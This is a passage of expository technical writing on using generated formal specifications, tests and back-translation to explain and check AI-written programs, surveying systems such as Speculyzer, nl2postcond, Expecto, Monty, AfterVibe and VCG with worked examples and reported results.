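Pu and colleagues build this reasoning up in three steps. A *literal listener* considers every segment that fits equally likely, so each of the four has a probability of 1/4. A *pragmatic speaker* prefers examples that make the literal listener more likely to find the right segment. For the segment 1–4, this speaker would be more likely to mention cells 1 and 4, since no other segment contains both. A *pragmatic listener* assumes that the examples come from such a speaker and works backwards. In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional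 to":

```
literal listener:    L0(program | examples) = 1 / (number of programs that fit the examples)
pragmatic speaker:   S1(next example | program, earlier examples) ∝ L0(program | all examples so far)
pragmatic listener:  L1(program | examples) ∝ S1(examples | program)
```

The first line applies to programs that fit the examples, and every other program gets 0. In the game, the pragmatic listener ranks the intended segment, 2–3, first by a small margin, giving it a probability of 31% and the others 28%, 21% and 19%.

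Pu and colleagues then tested the two listeners with 48 people. Each participant saw patterns of coloured symbols on a 7-by-7 grid and placed a few symbols as examples, from which a robot had to pick the right pattern out of 17,976. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one. Participants needed on average 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several said the pragmatic robot could infer a pattern's size from its corners, whereas the literal robot also had to be shown empty cells.

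In Speculyzer, the machine chooses the specification and a person has to interpret it, which reverses the roles in the experiment with robots. That experiment shows that people are good at choosing informative examples and benefit from a machine designed to account for this, but it doesn't show how well people interpret examples that a machine has chosen.

### The rule for choosing an explanation

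Key and colleagues derive the rule from a simple probability model. They consider all pairs of a sampled program and a sampled specification in which the program satisfies the specification, and they treat every such pair as equally likely. Suppose a reader sees only the specification s. Let N(s) be the number of candidates that satisfy it. If the chosen program p\* is one of them, the reader's probability for p\* is

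P(p\* | s) = 1 / N(s)

If p\* does not satisfy s, the probability is 0. Among the specifications that p\* satisfies, the best explanation is therefore the one that the fewest candidates satisfy. The formula is the one for Pu and colleagues' literal listener, with the sampled programs as the only possibilities. Their pragmatic speaker would be most likely to use the specification with the highest value.

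For example, suppose the request is to remove duplicates from a list, and Speculyzer has five candidates:

- A keeps the first copy of each number.
- B drops every number that occurs more than once.
- C keeps one copy of each number and sorts the result.
- D returns the list unchanged.
- E removes a number only if it equals the one just before it.

If the system has chosen B, it might have these three true specifications to choose from:

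| Specification | Candidates that satisfy it | P(B \| specification) |
|---|---|---|
| Every returned number comes from the input | A, B, C, D, E | 1/5 |
| No number occurs twice in the result | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | B | 1 |

The rule selects the last one. A user who wanted to keep one copy of each number can tell from it that B is the wrong program, but could not tell from the other two. Every candidate satisfies a vacuous specification, so it can never rank above an informative one.

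### Errors that all candidates share

The rule measures how informative a specification is only against the programs that the model happened to write. Suppose that all five candidates keep one copy of each number, although the user wanted to drop every repeated number. Four of them preserve the order of the list and one sorts it. The system has chosen one of the four and can show either of these examples:

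```
remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]   # all five satisfy it
remove_duplicates([2, 1]) == [2, 1]                  # four satisfy it
```

The first example would reveal the misunderstanding, but the rule ranks it below the second, which contains no duplicates. So when every candidate shares an error, a specification that exposes only that error ranks as low as a vacuous one, because every candidate satisfies it. If all the candidates behave identically, every true specification gets the same score, and the rule can't choose between them.

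The rule works better when the candidate programs implement different readings of the problem, as in Chen and colleagues' sorting problem. For the list [2, 1, 3], the first and last numbers add up to 5, which is odd, so the intended result is [1, 2, 3]. The winning programs added up the whole list, got 6, which is even, and returned [3, 2, 1]. An example with this output would be true of the winning programs and false of the correct ones, so it would have higher selectivity than an example for which both groups return the same output. A careful user could then notice the mistake.

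But such an example has to be among the sampled specifications, and Speculyzer samples them from the request, not from the chosen program. Suppose a program has a bug that affects lists with negative numbers. Most tests with negative numbers will state the right output, so the program will fail them. The failed tests can't serve as explanations because they aren't true of the program, and the remaining specifications mostly describe what it does correctly. The user learns about the bug only if the model made the same mistake when it wrote a test. One could avoid this by keeping the input of a failed test and replacing the expected output with what the program returns.

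### Relations that are not quite true

Speculyzer tests relations on only a few inputs, so even a top-ranked relation can be false for the program. In one example from the revised paper, the task is to compute the derivative of a polynomial from a list `xs` of its coefficients. The polynomial 3 + 2x + 5x² is the list [3, 2, 5], and its derivative, 2 + 10x, is the list [2, 10]. The top-ranked relation requires the output to have length `len(xs) - 1`.

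This explanation is good for most purposes because it is short and rules out programs that fail to drop the constant term. But for the empty list it requires an output of length −1, which is impossible, so the program violates the explanation on that input. The relation needs the precondition that the input has at least one coefficient. The user also sees the tested inputs, so they can at least notice that the empty list is missing.

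Selectivity makes this problem somewhat worse. If one relation is stronger than another, no more candidates satisfy it than satisfy the weaker one, so the rule never ranks it lower. But the stronger relation is also false wherever the weaker one is, and perhaps in other cases. Preferring selective relations therefore partly means preferring relations that are too strong, and only the tested inputs limit this preference.

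The rule also does not account for how hard a specification is to read. Among the five candidates, only B satisfies the relation "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input". That relation ties with the example ending in [1, 3, 4], although it covers every list and takes more thought to understand. A relation that repeats the program's code can tie with both.

This happens in practice. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared model-written specifications for 110 programs with those of experts. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition closer to the implementation than the expert's. The researchers shortened the generated specifications before comparing them, a step Speculyzer lacks.

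### The human study

To test whether programmers agree with the ranking, Li and colleagues showed eight programs to 22 programmers. Each program came with its request and three specifications: the top-ranked, the bottom-ranked and one chosen at random. The researchers told participants that the program passed all three but could still be wrong. Participants rated how useful each specification was for deciding whether the program was correct, on a scale from 1 to 7.

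One request was to determine whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The program returned `n % 2 == 0 and n >= 8`, and the participants saw these tests:

```
assert is_equal_to_sum_even(13) == False
assert is_equal_to_sum_even(8589934592) == True
assert is_equal_to_sum_even(12) == True
```

The program is correct, because the smallest such sum is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and increasing one of the terms can give any larger even number. A program without a check that n is even would pass the tests for 12 and 8589934592 but fail the one for 13. None of the three tests checks the boundary at 8, although the request includes the answers for 6 and 8.

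Participants rated the top-ranked specifications higher than those in the comparison group, giving them a median rating of about 5. The difference was statistically significant (p < .05) but small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, was 0.14, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If the ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a top-ranked specification would be higher than one from the comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

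The study used only eight programs, so the result may also depend on which problems the researchers chose. All eight were short Python functions, which a programmer can often check by reading the code. An explanation helps more when the code is too long or difficult to read, so the study may have underestimated the benefit for such programs. We also can't tell from the study whether the ranking still works for them.

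A more serious limitation is that the study measured how helpful people found the specifications, not whether the specifications helped them judge the programs correctly. A reader could give a high rating to a test that makes a wrong program look right. This is a concern because *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers often misjudge such assertions.

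### Later work

Direct successors to the selectivity rule are hard to find. Since 2025, researchers have mostly used agreement between programs and specifications to choose programs or discard bad tests, neither of which requires a user to read the specifications. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline for choosing among programs, with up to 500 generated tests for each problem. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's method, using agreement to decide which tests are valid.

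*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to programs that control industrial machines. The system writes several candidates, repairs those that don't compile, and chooses one using tests that the model wrote in a separate session. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%, and generating more than five candidates didn't raise it further. But the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well a specification explains a program, and a small sample is worse for that because it contains fewer wrong programs for the specification to rule out.

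Other researchers do ask how informative a specification is, but measure it differently. Like Endres and colleagues, *SpecMind* (2026) counts the mutants (wrong versions of the program) that a postcondition rejects. In one example, a search function returns −1 if it finds nothing. The model kept writing postconditions that began with "the result is −1 or", so a faulty program that always returns −1 would satisfy them all.

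Mutants could also help with errors that all candidates share. If all five "remove duplicates" programs keep one copy of each number, one mutant of the chosen program might drop the repeated numbers and another might keep them all. The example ending in [1, 2, 3, 4] would reject both mutants, while the example with [2, 1] would reject neither. Counting mutants together with the sampled programs would then put the more useful example first. This works only if the mutants change the right part of the behaviour, but it doesn't require any of the sampled programs to do what the user asked.

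Choosing one specification per function also becomes impractical in larger programs, where the user would still have hundreds to read. Lahiri sees more promise in class invariants. A class is a group of functions that work on the same stored data, and its invariant is a condition the data must satisfy before and after every operation. For a bank account, the invariant could be that the balance equals all deposits minus all withdrawals. According to Lahiri, one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions, which would make human review realistic.

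## Experiments on turning natural language into specifications

Speculyzer can only choose among specifications that a model has already written, so its explanations depend on how well the model translates the request. Researchers have studied this translation as a separate task since 2023. Endres and colleagues called the task nl2postcond, for "natural language to postcondition", and several later papers build on their measures.

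### Measuring a postcondition

Each problem in the experiments has a request, a reference solution and a set of test inputs that the model never sees. A postcondition is "test-set correct" if the reference solution satisfies it on every test input.

The models wrote ten postconditions for each problem and prompt. Some of the ten are usually wrong, so Endres and colleagues report accept@k, the chance that k postconditions picked at random from the ten include at least one correct one. If c out of m postconditions are correct, then

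```
accept@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
```

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With three correct postconditions out of ten, accept@1 is 0.3, accept@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92, and accept@10 is 1. A high accept@10 therefore means only that a correct postcondition is somewhere among the ten, and the user still has to find it.

A vacuous postcondition is always test-set correct, so a second measure is necessary. The bug-completeness score is the share of mutants that a postcondition rejects. If CM is the set of mutants, T the set of test inputs and c(i) the output of mutant c on input i, then

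```
score(post) = |{c in CM : post is false of (i, c(i)) for some i in T}| / |CM|
```

Every mutant must differ from the reference solution on at least one test input, and also from every other mutant.

Suppose the user in the "remove duplicates" example from the previous section wants B, which drops every number that occurs more than once. The other four candidates are then mutants: A keeps the first copy of each number, C also sorts the result, D changes nothing, and E removes a number only if it equals the one just before it.

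| Postcondition | Mutants it rejects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The result is a list | None | 0 |
| No number occurs twice in the result | D, E | 0.5 |
| Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | A, C, D, E | 1 |

The last postcondition accepts an empty list for every input. It still gets a perfect score because none of the four mutants returns an empty list. A score of 1 means that the postcondition rejects the mistakes that somebody thought to include or that a model happened to make.

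Software testers traditionally create mutants by changing one or two operators in a correct program, for example `<` to `<=`. Endres and colleagues objected that real bugs can differ from the correct program by much more than an operator, and that a person may write a subtle bug using different constructs, such as another kind of loop. So they asked GPT-3.5 to solve each problem 200 times and kept the distinct programs that failed a test. These "natural" mutants are mistakes the model made while trying to follow the request. Some problems had few of them, so the researchers generated another 200 programs with an instruction to include an error. The number of mutants per problem ranged from 4 to 233, with a median of 55.

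The deliberate errors were easier to detect. For every model and prompt, the average score was lower when only natural mutants counted. Testing specifications on planted bugs may therefore make them look stronger than they are against a code generator's real mistakes.

### What GPT-4 achieved in 2023

The main experiment used the 164 HumanEval problems with a larger collection of tests, on average 775 per problem. One prompt asked for a postcondition that covers the whole behaviour, and another for one that covers a single aspect. The researchers ran both with and without the reference solution in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-4, the best of the three models they tried:

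| Prompt | Accept@1 | Problems with a correct postcondition among ten | Natural mutants rejected | All mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole behaviour | 63% | 88% | 81% | 85% |
| Whole behaviour, with reference solution | 71% | 91% | 78% | 82% |
| One aspect | 77% | 96% | 40% | 52% |
| One aspect, with reference solution | 76% | 96% | 47% | 56% |

The paper's summary reports correct postconditions for up to 96% of problems and up to 81% of wrong programs (mutants) rejected on average, but these figures come from different prompts. The prompt that reached 96% produced postconditions that failed to reject most of the natural mutants, and the one that reached 81% produced wrong postconditions more often. The averages for rejected mutants also exclude postconditions that failed the correctness test. With the best prompt, 62% of the problems had at least one postcondition that was correct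 and rejected every mutant.

The researchers read 900 of the one-aspect postconditions and found that nearly half checked the type of the result, for instance that it is a whole number. Such checks rejected only 14% of the natural mutants. Equations between part of the result and some other expression rejected 82%, but they appeared in fewer than a fifth of the postconditions. GPT-4 therefore often chose an aspect from which a user would learn very little when the choice was left to it.

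Including the reference solution made no significant difference to correctness. It raised the completeness score by about 5%, just short of statistical significance. The researchers had the impression that the model had more often rewritten the solution as an assertion. Such a postcondition scores well but is no easier to read than the code.

About 1% of the same 900 postconditions passed every test but were wrong, all of them for a single problem whose tests missed some negative inputs. With HumanEval's original tests, which are far fewer, 7% of GPT-4's accept@10 successes would have been false. So even for functions of a few lines, a small set of tests misses a noticeable number of bad specifications.

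### Old bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues also tried to catch real bugs with postconditions. They used 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection drawn from 17 Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the repaired code and tests that expose the difference. A postcondition catches a bug if it passes every test on the repaired code and fails at least one on the faulty code.

One of the faulty functions wraps text, and its comment says that `width` is the number of characters to display per line. Because of a mistake in the indentation, every line after the first could be too long. From the comment, without seeing the function's code, GPT-4 wrote:

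```
assert rVal.toString().lines().allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

This means that no line of the result is longer than `width`. It restates one sentence of the documentation, so a reader can check it without understanding how the indentation works.

GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, together caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12%. GPT-4 alone caught 47 with its better prompt, which included the faulty code. Only 39% of the individual postconditions from that prompt passed the tests on the repaired code, and about another third compiled but failed. A developer who added all these postconditions to a project would get many false alarms, and would have no repaired version to help tell them apart from real bugs.

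Daikon, an older tool, runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run. For comparison, the researchers ran it on the faulty code for 101 bugs that other methods had caught. Its postconditions distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code in only three cases, and in two of these the condition was wrong in general. Conditions derived from a program's runs describe what the program does, including its mistakes, rather than what somebody wanted, so only a reader who knows the intent can notice the mistakes.

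### Scoring specifications that a computer can't run

A computer can check the Python and Java assertions above by running them, but it can't run a Dafny specification that begins "for all integers x", because there are infinitely many integers to try. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri proposed fixing the input and output to the values in a test and using symbolic reasoning to decide whether such a specification is true of them.

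The method needs only tests, not a reference solution. As Lahiri later summarised it, a specification passes the first check if it accepts the expected output of every test. The second check changes each expected output and counts how many of the changed outputs the specification rejects.

The GPT-4 specification for the common elements of two lists, which experts had labelled "strong", shows how this works. One of its two conditions prohibits repeats. The other reads, in Dafny:

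```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

`ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `==>` means "implies". Every number in the result must therefore be in both a and b, but the result can leave out numbers that are in both lists. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which means "exactly when", corrects this by requiring the result to include them.

Suppose a test says that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. Both versions accept this output. The following changed outputs tell them apart:

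| Changed output | Original, with `==>` | Corrected, with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |

The original version scores 2 out of 5 and the corrected one scores 4 out of 5. The fifth output is acceptable if order doesn't matter. When the result is fixed to [2], the corrected condition is false because 3 is in both lists but not in the result, so no infinite search is necessary.

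The two versions differ by one character, which expert reviewers overlooked. Across the evaluation, the automated scores revealed three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications that people had missed. But the score depends on which changes to the output are tested. If [2, 3, 4] had been the only changed output, the original version would have scored 100%. Lahiri considers choosing the changes the harder half of the problem, because they should resemble the mistakes that people and models naturally make.

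Researchers now also use such scores to train models. According to Lahiri, the Auto-Verus system used them to filter generated specifications and proofs for training data, and its proofs succeeded 3.6 times as often as those of GPT-4o prompted without examples. *SpecRL* uses the completeness score as a reward in reinforcement learning, with about 12 tests per program. The model gets no reward for ruling out types of mistakes that are missing from those tests.

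### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks often include a reference specification. This permits a stronger comparison than tests do, because a proof that the generated specification agrees with the reference covers all inputs, while tests cover only the listed ones. *VERINA* first has language models try to prove this agreement in Lean. One proof must show that the generated specification accepts nothing the reference rejects, and the other that it accepts everything the reference accepts. *VERINA* also tests both properties, using correct outputs that a specification should accept and incorrect ones that it should reject.

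VeriSpecGen (Ye, Yang and colleagues, *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, 2026) has the best result on this task among the systems discussed here. It divides the request into small requirements, writes tests for each, and records which test belongs to which requirement. When the generated specification fails a test, the model rewrites only the clause for the requirement that the test belongs to. For "remove duplicates", if a test of the output's order failed, the model would write a new clause about order and leave the others unchanged.

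With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen reached 86.6% on *VERINA*'s specification task. Across several models, it improved on simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points. The record of requirements might also help readers see which part of the request each clause came from. However, a model writes both the requirements and the tests, so if it misunderstands the request, the tests will be based on the same misunderstanding and won't catch it.

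Ye and colleagues also used the system's intermediate steps as training data. They started with 12,901 programming problems that shared no sequence of ten words with *VERINA*, and obtained 6,842 specifications and about 344,000 training examples. Training on these raised other models' specification scores by 62% to 106% relative to their original scores.

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) breaks the specification itself into parts. In one of its problems, some cells of a rectangular field contain walls, and a bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column. The program must decide whether one bomb can destroy every wall and, if so, where to put it. Expecto first writes an outline of the specification. If the program answers yes, the position it gives must be valid and clear all the walls. If it answers no, there must be no valid position that clears all the walls. Expecto leaves "valid position"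 and "clears all the walls" as English descriptions in the outline, then turns them into logic one at a time.

This lets Expecto find some errors before the specification is complete. Suppose the model counts rows and columns from 0 when it defines a valid position. The request includes an example with a single-cell field and a bomb at (1, 1), which this definition excludes. A logic solver can show that the example contradicts the specification, however the model later defines "clears all the walls". Expecto then returns the error to the model to fix.

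Lee and Heo count a specification as a success if it accepts every right output and rejects more than half of the wrong ones. They compared Expecto, which used the small model GPT-4.1-mini, with the two nl2postcond prompts:

| Method | Successes on 164 HumanEval problems | Successes on 127 harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| nl2postcond, whole behaviour | 86 | 24 |
| nl2postcond, one aspect | 83 | 21 |
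| Expecto, without examples | 93 | 40 |
| Expecto, with three examples | 103 | 59 |

Working in parts helps much more on the harder problems, which come from programming competitions, than on short functions, probably because a short function has few parts to separate. Three input-output examples from the user also help considerably.

These figures depend on how Lee and Heo made the wrong outputs. They shuffled the right outputs among the inputs, so the "remove duplicates" input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might be paired with [7, 9], the right output for another list. The condition that every returned number occurs once in the input rejects [7, 9], so it could count as a success even though it wrongly accepts an empty list. A natural mistake is usually closer to the right answer than a shuffled output, and therefore harder to reject.

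Lee and Heo tested 501 methods (functions) with real bugs from Defects4J in their other experiment. Expecto wrote specifications for 42 of them that accepted all the correct behaviour and caught the bug, compared with 6 and 14 for the nl2postcond prompts. For another 401 methods (80%), its specification accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug.

One of the methods calculates the number of ways to choose k items from n. It fails for large n because an intermediate value overflows. Expecto's specification included the standard formula and the documented limit of n ≤ 66. The one-aspect nl2postcond prompt produced the assertion that the result is at least 1, which is true of every valid answer but also of many invalid ones.

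A score of 86.6% on *VERINA* can't be compared directly with 103 successes out of 164 for Expecto, because the models, languages and definitions of success all differ. Even within one benchmark, a single number can combine different kinds of result. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) proposes reporting four results separately: whether the specification is valid in its formal language, how similar it is to the reference, whether it is logically equivalent to the reference, and how it behaves on examples. Similarity and equivalence can give opposite results, as they do for the two "common elements" specifications. The paper also proposes counting timeouts and unsupported features separately from failures, so that a specification isn't counted as wrong because the solver was slow.

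*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) addresses the same practical difficulty for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It evaluates specifications by symbolic verification and by translating them into code that can be run on the test cases. It also examines whether language models can judge specifications instead.

### Back-translation

The measures above need a reference or a set of tests with known answers, and a user with a new request usually has neither. Back-translation needs only the request. A model translates the formal specification back into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original request.

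*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines back-translation with running the code. Its system, Monty, has a model write five candidate assertions from an English statement about a Java method. Monty compiles each assertion and uses a fuzzer, a tool that generates many inputs automatically, to see whether the assertion itself causes errors and whether it is true of the method.

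A language model also describes each candidate in English. Given a second prompt, a model then splits this description and the original statement into clauses and checks that each clause in one has a counterpart in the other. The result is a score from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match. Monty averages eight of these scores and discards candidates whose average is below 0.6.

Monty does not assume that the code is right, because a user may want to use the assertion to find bugs. It therefore keeps both the best-scoring candidate that passed the fuzzer's tests and the best-scoring one that failed. If both exist, it looks for an input that distinguishes them, shows the user that case, and keeps the candidate that agrees with the user's answer.

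#### The null example

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a method that inserts an element into a list. The English statement is that, if the index is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. One of the candidates contains this comparison:

```
list.get(index).equals(element)
```

The assertion calls the `equals` method of whatever is now stored at the index. Java lists can contain null, which stands for the absence of an object and has no methods. If somebody inserts null, the method being checked works as it should, but the assertion fails with an error. A correct assertion has to handle null separately.

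The faulty candidate translates back into English as a statement that the element at the index equals the inserted element. This describes the code fairly and matches the original statement, so the candidate received a perfect score of 1.0. The mistake does not show in the translation because the English sentence is the same whether or not the comparison handles null.

The 0.6 threshold removed only one of the four faulty candidates in the example, whereas compiling and running them exposed problems in all four. One of the other three candidates scored 1.0, even though an extra parenthesis kept it from compiling. Faulty candidates got past the threshold partly because Liu and colleagues instructed the judging model to concentrate on structure and ignore fine details. They wanted it to tolerate differences in phrasing, but those details can make an assertion wrong.

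Back-translation also can't resolve an ambiguous request. Liu and colleagues point out that people use "positive" to mean either above zero or zero and above, so both x > 0 and x ≥ 0 can be faithful translations of "x is positive". Both may pass a comparison of the texts, and only the user knows which is right.

#### How much Monty helps

The main dataset has 416 statements about Java classes that store collections of things, and a smaller one has 39 statements written by hand. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, precision rose from 75% to 91.6% on the first and from 64% to 85% on the second. Precision here is the share of returned assertions that are equivalent to the reference. Monty is allowed to return nothing, so the numbers of correct, wrong and missing answers are more informative:

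| Model and statements | First candidate: correct / wrong | Monty: correct / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 416 main | 312 / 104 | 315 / 29 / 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 39 handwritten | 25 / 14 | 23 / 4 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 66 false | 11 / 55 | 5 / 17 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, 96 from the main set | 85 / 11 | 87 / 4 / 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 96 from the main set | 87 / 9 | 88 / 7 / 1 |

For the smaller model, nearly all the improvement comes from withholding wrong answers. The number of correct answers hardly changes on the main set and falls slightly on the handwritten set. This can still be useful, because a user may prefer no explanation to a false one. Stronger models leave less room for improvement. With Claude Opus 4.8, Monty eliminated only two of nine wrong answers.

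The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to check generated code. In these 66 cases, the researchers made the English statement false of the code, as it would be if a user misunderstood the program. Monty with Qwen2.5-Coder returned 22 assertions, of which 17 were wrong. GPT-oss, a larger open model, did better, with 38 correct out of 62. Liu and colleagues suspect that models tend to write assertions that look valid, even when the statement they are translating is false.

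The judging model contributed little. On the main dataset, 85% of GPT-oss's first candidates were correct before any judging. The threshold kept 99% of the correct candidates, and 88% of the candidates it kept were correct, so it removed few of the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.659 over all datasets, but only 0.510 for code with planted bugs. When a model compared the formal assertion with the English statement directly, without back-translation, the overall AUC was 0.622. Comparing clause by clause in both directions is therefore somewhat better than asking a model for a direct comparison, but neither method is reliable enough to approve a specification on its own.

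The query to the user hardly affected these results. It was relevant in only 9 of the 416 main tasks, counting only tasks where at least one of the two remaining candidates was right. It led to the right choice in all nine with GPT-oss and in seven with Qwen2.5-Coder.

#### Other round trips

Other systems apply the same idea to finished proofs. Liu and colleagues mention claimcheck, which Fernanda Graciolli and Nada Amin published in February 2026. It translates lemmas that the Dafny verifier has already proved back into English, to find those that don't match what their author meant. As with the null example, this check can miss an error if the English description leaves out the detail that is wrong.

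A round trip can also go through the code. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) starts from a finished coding session with an AI assistant and has a model write a specification in ordinary language. A second model, which is given neither the session nor the code, then tries to recreate the program from the specification. If the new program behaves differently from the original, the specification was missing something.

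In one AfterVibe example, a program deletes old records from several stores. The developer's summary described the change well enough for a colleague, but it left out that failed reads had to be counted separately from failed deletions. The program rebuilt from the summary merged the two cases and failed to compile. It scored 0.5 out of 6, while the one rebuilt from the AfterVibe specification scored 6. Across 72 projects at a company, AfterVibe's average score was 5.06, which rose to 5.74 after further revisions.

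Rebuilding the program can expose omissions that back-translation would miss, because a vague sentence can match another vague sentence but may be useless for writing the code. But a machine can't check these specifications directly. Running tests accounts for half of the score, and the rest includes judgements by language models.

### Stand-ins for the user's intent

All these experiments use something a computer can process as a stand-in for what the user wants. For HumanEval, it is the reference solution. The "remove duplicates" solution removes every copy of any repeated number, so a postcondition that describes keeping one copy counts as an error, although the request allows it. A model can raise its score by matching the reading the benchmark's author intended, but a user who makes the same request may intend the other one. The model may even have been trained on the answer, because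 the problems were in StarChat's training data and possibly in GPT-4's.

Monty's main dataset goes further in this direction, because Liu and colleagues began with the formal assertions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe them in English. Each request therefore describes an answer the model had already seen. Real users usually write before any precise version exists, and they leave out cases they haven't thought of. The 39 handwritten statements only partly fix this problem, since the researcher who wrote them was also matching given assertions.

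*AfterVibe* treats the coding session as representing the developer's intent, including whatever the developer accepted without comment. A good specification of the session will therefore include any mistakes the developer overlooked, and a faithful reconstruction will reproduce them.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the user who answers Monty's question. They ran the reference assertion on the distinguishing case, so the reply always agreed with the reference. A real programmer, asked what should be true after inserting null into a list, might not have an answer, or might give one without noticing the difference between the two candidates.

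## Programs proved correct against specifications that say too little

The measures in the previous section compare a specification with something outside it, such as a reference solution, a set of tests or the original request. When a model writes a program together with a specification and a proof, researchers can use the simpler measure of whether the verifier accepts the result. But the verifier only checks the program against the specification the model wrote, and a specification that requires almost nothing is the easiest to satisfy.

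### What acceptance establishes

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with a request to return the maximum of a list. In their example, the specification only requires the result to be zero or more. In Dafny, such a program could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
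  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The first line defines a condition named `MaxCorrect`, and the method's `ensures` line states that the result meets this condition. For [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0. The verifier correctly accepts the program because 0 is not negative. A user who reads only the `ensures` line would probably conclude from the name that someone had proved the result to be the maximum.

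If the list can contain negative numbers, the condition is also too strong. The maximum of [−5, −3] is −3, which violates the condition, so the verifier would reject a correct program and accept the one that always returns 0.

If Dafny accepts a program, then for every permitted input the program finishes, avoids errors such as reading past the end of a list, and returns an output that meets the postcondition. This guarantee can be useful even if the postcondition is weak. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) includes a C function that adds a number to the end of a linked list, in which each element stores the address of the next. Its contract requires only that the list contain no cycle before or after the call. A function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy this contract, but the proof still rules out null-pointer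 errors and memory leaks.

A verifier's rejection is just as hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues asked language models to write the specifications needed to verify 303 C functions. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. Most of the errors came from poor knowledge of this verifier, such as its syntax and its rules for reasoning about memory.

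### Accepted programs without postconditions

Vempaty and colleagues measured how much the specifications of accepted programs guarantee. They reproduced a system that Yue Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula published in 2025 (Yue Li is not the Li of the Speculyzer papers). In it, a model writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. In the reproduction, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks.

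Vempaty and colleagues then counted the accepted programs that had any postcondition, and those with a postcondition that refers to a condition or function from a separate specification file, as the `ensures` line above refers to `MaxCorrect`. A program can check for such a reference in less than a hundredth of a second, without running a prover.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
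|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that refer to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains most of the gap. It contains a worked example, taken from the original system, in which the method has no postcondition and the expected outputs appear in `expect` statements. Dafny checks these statements when the program runs but assumes they are true during verification. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting only the acceptance rate, not the system, which was not designed to state postconditions.

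Most of the programs were also right, with 92.6% passing the tests on HumanEval. Users of such a system usually get a working program, but its proof contains no information about what the program computes.

The last row of the table is a poor measure of empty specifications, as Vempaty and colleagues point out. If a method doubles a number, `ensures result == 2 * x` fully specifies its output but fails the check because it refers to no separate definition. The `MaxCorrect` program passes the check. The row above, which counts any postcondition, is better evidence that most of these programs had no specification worth reading.

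#### A system that requires a specification

The second experiment used VCG, a system that Vempaty and colleagues built. It rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separate specification. Before they added this rule, an audit found that about 27% of the accepted components would have failed it.

When VCG was run on two sets of Rust problems, every component passed both the verifier and the reference check in 1,080 programs for the first set and 1,545 for the second. Of these programs, 11.48% in the first set and 14.82% in the second failed hidden tests. A bad specification could cause such failures, but so could a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests, and the totals don't show how many failures each caused.

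Vempaty and colleagues used the benchmark's specification check on the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests. The check turns the postcondition into executable code and tests whether this code accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. It also compares the precondition with a reference. Only 535 programs, or 40.7%, passed. All 1,316 had already been verified and had passed the hidden tests, so the failures presumably lie in the specifications. Hidden tests can't find this problem because they run the program without using the specification. For somebody who wants to use the specification as an explanation, this is the more important of the two problems.

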